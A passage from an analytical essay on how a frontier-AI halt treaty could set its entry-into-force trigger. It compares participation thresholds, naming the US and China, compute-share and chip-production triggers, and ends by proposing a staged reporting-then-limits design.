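Two could still be a sensible number if the two states were the leading AI powers. Suppose each of them would get 20 if both stopped and 0 if neither did. If only one stopped, it would get −10, and its rival would pull ahead and get 25. The table shows what one power gets under Miotti's clause, depending on whether some third state also ratifies:

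| Third state | Other power | If it ratifies | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Ratifies | 20 | 0 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Ratifies | Ratifies | 20 | 25 |
| Ratifies | Stays out | −10 | 0 |

The clause works well as long as no third state ratifies, because neither power can be bound alone and each is pivotal if the other ratifies. Once a third state ratifies, each power does better by staying out, whatever the other does. That state might have no AI industry and so give up almost nothing by joining. If it ratified after one of the powers had, it would bind that power without its rival, and a power that foresaw this would hesitate to ratify first.

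A member could leave on the same terms as in the test ban treaty, with six months' notice, which might be too slow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, an American government bound without China could lose its whole lead during the notice period.

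Miotti drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the withdrawal article closely follows the NPT's wording, but the entry condition does not. Article IX of the NPT required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, so neither superpower could be bound without the other.

### A draft with no starting condition

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the institute's proposal, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and appears on the website If Anyone Builds It. None of the draft's 15 articles sets a condition for entry into force, although several depend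 on the date the treaty takes effect. For example, members have 120 days from that date to move all large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities.

This is probably an oversight, since the drafters describe the text as illustrative and say that they are not well versed in international law. The omission still matters because, under article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty with no starting condition enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound, unless they have agreed on another condition.

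If the United States and China were the only states negotiating the treaty, this default would serve them well. Neither could be bound without the other, and no third state could disrupt the arrangement by ratifying early. But each additional negotiating state would get a veto, and many vetoes could stall the treaty, as they have stalled the test ban.

MIRI's two versions suggest different founding groups. In the report by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and other states can be added later. In the website's draft, the Council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. If that means two-thirds of all 15 seats, at least ten states would have to join before the Council could approve an inspection or appoint a director. The draft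 would then have a participation threshold for the agency but not for the members' duties, so two states could be bound by the ban with no working body to check their compliance.

The website's draft does much more about states that stay outside. Its members by default would not sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and as a last resort could sabotage or attack facilities in any country that was trying to build superintelligence. In the ten-state game, an outsider to a treaty of seven gets 21 because it keeps polluting. If the members could force it to stop, it would get 14, the same as it would get by joining, so it would gain nothing by staying out.

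How well this would work depends on who joined first. A ban on chip sales hurts outsiders only if the members control the supply, as Montreal's members did with ozone-depleting chemicals. The draft has no condition to ensure that they do. The threat of force is least credible against a nuclear power, and two of the states closest to building superintelligence are nuclear powers.

The draft is also unusually hard to leave. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state normally gains by leaving a treaty because it no longer has to restrain itself, but without chips it could do little with that freedom. This requirement would discourage departures if the members could enforce it. It also makes joining riskier, so a government would want to know who else was bound before it ratified.

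Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must eventually cover all countries. They think a US-China agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple years". They expect the two governments to bring in other countries with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure, sanctions and visa bans. This resembles the Montreal Protocol more than the pure threshold mechanism, because individual rewards and penalties would induce each later member to join, whether or not it was pivotal.

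### Conditions on risk

A treaty can also make its duties conditional on danger. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which government safety institutes would audit every model above a training-compute limit. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its development paused.

This condition determines only what members must do. The proposal doesn't set a minimum level of participation for the treaty to enter into force, though its drafters say the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. Without a threshold, the United States could be obliged to pause a dangerous American model while a Chinese company outside the treaty carried on with a similar one.

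A risk condition can nevertheless weaken the incentive to free ride. Suppose that a new system is dangerous in one case out of five, and that one state's restraint is then worth 12 to each of the ten states. In the other four cases it is worth only 0.75. The average is 3, as in the original game, so states would still have the usual incentive to free ride on a treaty that always required restraint. If the treaty required restraint only in the dangerous cases, each state would give up 10 and gain 12 from its own restraint. No state would gain by staying out, and the treaty could work without a threshold.

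But the states would have to agree on which cases were dangerous, and the science is not yet good enough for them to do that with much confidence. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country. A government could then join the treaty, benefit when others paused, and rely on a lenient institute at home. A participation threshold could not prevent this free riding, because it would happen at the audit instead of at ratification.

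In early 2025, when Scholefield and colleagues were writing, China had no official national safety institute, although five Chinese institutions between them did similar work.

The other proposals in their review mostly try to attract members with benefits. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge, would create a joint laboratory to develop models above 10²³ operations and ban everyone from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Robert Trager and colleagues would certify countries that meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The campaign group PauseAI would prioritize bringing in the United States and China, followed by the EU. Scholefield and colleagues' list of incentives for states to sign includes shared research, shared benefits and trade, but not a rule that makes the treaty's start depend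 on who has joined.

This omission is surprising because people often explain the AI race by pointing to what rivals would do. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him. In terms of the ten-state game, he doesn't think he is pivotal. A developer with that view might promise to stop if its rivals did, which would work like an informal threshold. But a treaty clause would also provide a list of who has to agree, a depositary to count them and a date on which everyone becomes bound at once. Without these, each company could wait for the others and still claim to be willing.

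### Separate clubs

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have not joined the same binding AI agreement. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention and China has not. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that China and 28 other countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish that organization in Shanghai. None of the founders it names, which include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, has signed the convention.

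The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI. Joining such a body brings influence and perhaps technical help, so states have little reason to stay out and leave the work to others. Its 29 signatures, like the convention's 21, are therefore poor evidence of how many governments would accept a burdensome limit on their own developers.

The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. If negotiators also copied the NPT's entry condition, they would have to decide which governments' ratification to require. The NPT entered into force in 1970 without China and France, which both already had nuclear weapons and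 did not join until 1992.

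## Designing a trigger for a frontier AI agreement

A trigger should require participation by the states needed to make restraint worthwhile. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a joint halt with China would gain perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. The smallest agreement worth having therefore includes both countries, and a lasting one has to cover everyone who could build frontier AI systems.

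### Whose restraint matters

Recent measurements fit the six-month estimate fairly well. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that in October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because the United States was restricting the chips that Chinese companies could rent and American developers were making their models harder to copy.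 Both could be right, because a difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months.

Chinese developers would need six months to draw level, and overtaking could take longer. Part of their speed comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation, but that the actual lead was about 6.5 months (summarised in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If the United States paused, Chinese developers would eventually have no stronger model to learn from.

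A unilateral pause would still use up the American lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels sufficient, the United States will restrain itself only when China does.

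The estimate of a couple of years for a third country is harder to check. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A third country could therefore start close to the frontier. But the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of frontier models in a dataset that Poleg charts, so other countries have much less experience of training at that scale. The length of a two-country halt would depend largely on whether they could keep large numbers of chips away from everyone else.

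### Where a threshold game fits

Between the two leading powers, a threshold game is a good description if both prefer a joint halt to a race. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips that can prove how their owners use them, model when this is so. Joint restraint is worth 1 to each power, winning the race is worth W, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first power to defect would win if it didn't. Neither power gains by defecting if

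W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, restraint is stable as long as p is below 74 per cent. If d is above a third, neither power would race however good its chances. (Aarne and Petrie give the general cut-off as 1/W, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/W.)

The decision to join works the same way, except that one power starts ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it refuses to join. With a 20 per cent risk, racing is worth 0.96, so it joins. The laggard has much more to gain from a treaty, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it even at the 10 per cent risk. It could therefore offer the leader concessions and still be better off.

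A participation threshold helps only when both powers would rather stop together than race. It then protects whichever ratifies first from being bound alone. If the leader prefers to race, a threshold that requires its ratification guarantees that the treaty fails. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that accepted this argument would, by contrast, have a reason not to build one whatever its rivals did.

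The game fits less well beyond the two powers. In the ten-state game, seven members achieve 70 per cent of the benefit of full cooperation, but one developer outside the agreement could undo a halt on superintelligence. Most states also have no frontier developer to restrain, so ratification requires little of them and adds little. Some of them still matter because they host chips or make the equipment to produce them. Making such a state pivotal is less useful than giving it a reason to control those chips.

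### Who could block at current compute shares

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, reports that traditional supercomputing powers such as the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan now play only marginal roles.

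Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate, uses customs records and Chinese production data. It reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent elsewhere. The earlier estimate of 15 per cent for China used different methods, so the drop to 10 per cent may not be a real decline. According to an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new compute rose from 60–63 per cent in 2022–24 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

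Under the veto rule, a state or group can block a treaty if its share exceeds 100 minus the threshold. The table shows who could do so if China and the other countries acted separately:

| Share threshold | 2025 shares (US 75, China 15, others 10) | 2026 shares (US 72, China 10, others 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | US | US |
| 80% | US | US |
| 86% | US, China | US, others with more than 14% |
| 91% | US, China, others with more than 9% | US, China, others with more than 9% |

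With a 60 per cent threshold, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone and be bound without China. On the 2025 shares, only a threshold above 85 per cent requires both countries to join. Such a threshold also gives a veto to any group of countries that stay out and together hold 15 per cent, but all countries other than these two held only 10 per cent. A threshold above 85 per cent but no higher than 90 would therefore have given a veto to the United States and China and nobody else.

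No threshold does this on the 2026 shares. China has a veto only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, and at that level other countries with little more than half of the remaining compute could also block the treaty. If negotiators had chosen 86 per cent based on the older figures, the treaty could enter into force without China on the newer ones.

### Five triggers compared

Compute share is only one of the things a trigger could count. The table compares five triggers, using the 2025 shares because they are the more favourable to a compute threshold:

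| Trigger | Who is pivotal | Who can extract concessions | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 states | In practice, nobody | Nobody | The treaty starts without the state that refused |
| 86% of compute | US, China | US, China | Either power blocks the treaty, but no other single state can |
| US and China by name | US, China | US, China | Either power blocks the treaty, whatever its share |
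| 55 states and 86% of compute | US, China | US, China | As for 86%, but the treaty must also wait for 55 states |
| 80% of AI chip production | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan blocks the treaty, but neither the US nor China can |

States with almost no compute between them could meet a threshold of 55 ratifications. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 139 would have to stay out to block the treaty, so the threshold would not discourage free riding. It would suit light duties such as reporting, but if the treaty limited training, it could bind a country with a promising AI company while the leading developers carried on training.

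Naming the two powers gives the same vetoes as an 86 per cent threshold did in 2025, and nobody has to count chips. But if a third country became a leading developer, the list would be out of date and the treaty could enter into force without that country.

Both powers could ask for something in return for ratifying. China might want an end to American controls on chip exports, and the United States might want more intrusive inspections. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the United States has the stronger position because, as the leader, it gives up more by joining. The last to ratify would also have an advantage, as Russia did with Kyoto. The two governments could remove the advantage of ratifying last by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day.

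A double rule adds broad support, which may help with inspections and trade controls. But the required number of members doesn't change the two powers' incentives, and waiting to reach it could delay the limits for months after both powers were ready. It would be better to start the limits when the two powers join and bring in the wider membership later.

The production trigger would make different states pivotal. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Executives quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, call its manufacturing capacity the bottleneck on further growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, so China would be pivotal only at a threshold close to 100 per cent. If the clause also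 counted chipmaking machines, the Netherlands would gain a veto, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type.

Shares of chip production show which countries could cut off the supply of chips, but not whose developers need to stop. A count of finished chips would also miss China's leverage over supply, which comes from having some 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China also claims Taiwan as its own territory and would probably object to a treaty that needed Taiwan's ratification. A production condition is more useful for deciding when to ban chip sales to outsiders, since the ban works only if members control the supply.

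### Attributing chips to countries

Any clause that uses compute share needs a rule for assigning chips to states. China's share depends on the rule:

| What the count covers | China's share | China has a veto above |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that ended up in China | about 10% | 90% |
| The same, plus power rented abroad | about 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Electrical capacity of chips, by owner | about 11% | 89% |
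| Number of chips | 18% | 82% |

The 11 per cent comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* and the 18 per cent from Banyan Hill's summary of Epoch AI's data. The 12.5 per cent is a rough calculation that uses an estimate in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which put remote access to foreign data centres at about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026. If the 10 per cent covers only chips inside China, it represents the other four-fifths, and the total is 12.5 per cent.

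Location is the easiest of these rules to verify, because a data centre stays where it is and the host government can let inspectors in. But a count by location can give a country weight for chips that its companies don't use, such as the chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use to develop AI. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

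Counted by owner, an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute belonged to five American companies at the end of 2025: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. However, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The estimates also rest partly on analysts' reports and company accounts, which may be good enough for research but would be a weak basis for deciding when a treaty takes effect.

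The remaining option is to count chips by the company that controls their use. The United States did this in an export rule of 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and intermediaries that knowingly serve one.

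ChinaTalk's account also shows how hard such a rule is to draft. The rule it describes did not at first cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, a company with a short-video platform that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Officials would have to establish whether that customer was using its chips to recommend videos or to train models. Shared ownership adds another complication. Pacific Forum describes a Malaysian data centre that Malaysia's YTL and China's GDS developed together, with clients that include a partly Chinese-owned company from Singapore.

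A treaty could count chips toward its entry-into-force threshold by where they are located, but assign duties according to who controls them. Malaysia would then get credit for the chips on its territory, while China would have to restrain Chinese companies wherever they trained models.

The unit used to count chips also matters. Researchers usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents" according to how fast they do arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. Those chips count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Arithmetic speed is the better unit for a treaty that limits training, but it would understate what China could do with existing models.

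### Undeclared chips and reasons to misreport

No rule can assign chips that nobody has found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, and the range of thresholds that would have made exactly the two powers pivotal in 2025 is equally wide.

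Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. That range is about 2 to 9 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's report. For its estimate, Epoch AI combined evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence of their resale in China. Official records conflict too. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A Federal Reserve (2026) note presents its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

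Governments would have reasons to misreport these numbers in either direction. Suppose the threshold is 86 per cent and China has 15 per cent of the compute. If China hid the third of its chips that smugglers had supplied, it would avoid questions about smuggling but lose its veto. A state that wants a veto therefore has a reason to declare all its chips or exaggerate, while a state that expects the treaty to start anyway has a reason to hide chips from the treaty's inspectors.

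An outsider could also inflate its figures to keep the treaty from starting. If members had 86 of the world's 100 units of compute and an outsider claimed two more than it had, the members' share would fall to 84.3 per cent. Inspectors could detect this more easily than hidden chips, because the outsider would have to show them chips that did not exist. But an outsider has no duty to let inspectors in, so the treaty could count only compute that inspectors had checked or that appeared in exporters' records.

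### Frozen figures and a falling compute requirement

A frozen baseline would reduce the scope for such manoeuvres, but it would go out of date much faster than Kyoto's did. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips installed after the baseline date would make up 70 per cent of the total after one year and 91 per cent after two. Growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, the newer chips would still make up 84 per cent after two years.

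Fast growth would not matter if every country's capacity grew at the same rate, but forecasts disagree about whether China's share will rise or fall. Europe 2031 assumes that it will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to around 1 per cent by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory chips. A frozen table of shares would settle which states had a veto, but by the time states ratified, those might not be the ones whose restraint mattered.

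Compute share is also a loose guide to who could break the treaty. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers at all, according to Epoch AI. How many countries could break a training-compute limit depends mainly on where negotiators set it. Koopmanschap and Barten list published proposals that would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long different facilities would need to reach each level, assuming that an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of this:

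| Facility | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would affect only the owners of very large clusters, most of them in a few countries. But any country with a thousand H100s, about 0.006 per cent of the world's compute, could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. A facility of that size is too small to affect whether a threshold based on share of compute is met, and it might also escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

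Algorithmic progress has the same effect. As developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, negotiators have to lower the limit to keep covering dangerous systems, and more countries can then exceed it. Countries with 90 per cent of the world's compute might therefore account for a smaller part of the danger each year. The American lead is sixteenfold in compute but only about half a year in time, which suggests that compute share is already a poor measure of capability.

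### A staged agreement

These problems favour naming the two powers for the costly duties and using compute share only where a mistake would do little harm. One possible design has two stages:

| Part | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 20 states ratify | Members report AI chips, large data centres and large training runs |
| Training limits | The US and China both ratify the limits | The limits bind every member that has accepted them |
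| Deadline | Two years after reporting begins | If either power is missing, ratifications of the limits lapse and reporting continues |
| Continuing minimum | Either power withdraws | The limits are suspended for everyone |
| Review | Members' compute share falls below 80% | Members meet within 90 days |

A state could ratify both parts at once or begin with reporting.

The low trigger for reporting could produce a register of countries with hardly any chips. Without the United States and China, the register would leave out about 82 per cent of the world's compute by location. But smaller countries hold some useful information. Malaysia knows which servers cross its borders, and the Netherlands knows where ASML's machines go. If states at both ends of a trade reported it, mismatches like the one between the Malaysian and Chinese records would show up sooner. Reporting is a small burden compared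 with a training limit, so the early members would lose little even if neither the United States nor China joined.

Naming the United States and China lets either of them block the training limits or demand concessions for joining, but each already has this power in practice because the other is unlikely to hold back alone. The threat that the limits will not take effect without them is also credible, as it would not be for a country whose absence made little difference. The test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, which gives the same power to some states that the others could do without, and it has still not entered into force.

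A limit on two powers would still let a third catch up eventually, but the two could use the time before then to bring in the main producers and hosts of AI chips. Once members controlled, say, 90 per cent of production, they could stop selling AI chips to outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with ozone-depleting chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough today for members to track new chips. Existing chips would be harder to control, so the ban would slow a determined outsider but might not stop it.

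The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and either power could refuse to lower it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem for rules built into chips, where anyone whose approval is needed to renew the rules can demand concessions in return. One of their remedies is a restrictive baseline that applies when the rules expire. A treaty could copy this by lowering the limit each year unless both powers agreed to keep it unchanged, so that neither could block a reduction alone. A power that disliked the new limit could still withdraw, which would discourage negotiators from making the automatic cuts very steep.

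The deadline in this design mainly protects the first power to ratify. If the United States accepted the limits and China delayed, the interim duty in article 18 of the Vienna Convention could restrain American developers for years, as it may have restrained ratifiers of the test ban. The deadline would end that duty after two years. By then, at the recent rate of growth, the world would have about eleven times as much AI compute, so both governments would need to revisit the limits and inspections anyway. The deadline may put little pressure on governments to ratify, since those close to agreement would rather extend it than start again, but the design does not depend on that pressure.

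The fallback must not leave the United States bound while China is free, or China could gain by refusing. Continued reporting avoids this because it gives both countries information without giving either a lead. If both countries were ready soon after the deadline, they could ratify the limits again. That would require another round of domestic approval, which is difficult, particularly in the United States, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate.

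The continuing minimum is the most dangerous, because a rule that suspends the limits when one power leaves could set off a new race. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement that only verifies how members use their chips leaves them with a large stock of computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all of it for forbidden training, and the race that followed might be faster than the one the treaty had stopped.

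Keeping the other power bound would be worse, because it would reward the one that left. In the earlier example with two powers, a member that leaves gains 5 if the other stays bound, but loses 20 if a continuing minimum releases both. Negotiators could reduce the danger of a sudden race by requiring six months' notice and keeping the largest data centres under inspection during that time. The remaining power would need the right to resume training immediately if inspectors found that the departing power had already done so.

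The 80 per cent review is the only part of the design that depends on compute share. On the 2026 figures, the United States and China start with 82 per cent, so an error of a few points could trigger an unnecessary review. The members would then hold a meeting they didn't need, but the same error in an entry-into-force clause could bind one power without the other. If the share really had fallen below 80 per cent, the meeting could decide whether to offer better terms to the outside state whose share was growing, tighten chip sales, or add that state to the list of those whose withdrawal suspends the limits.
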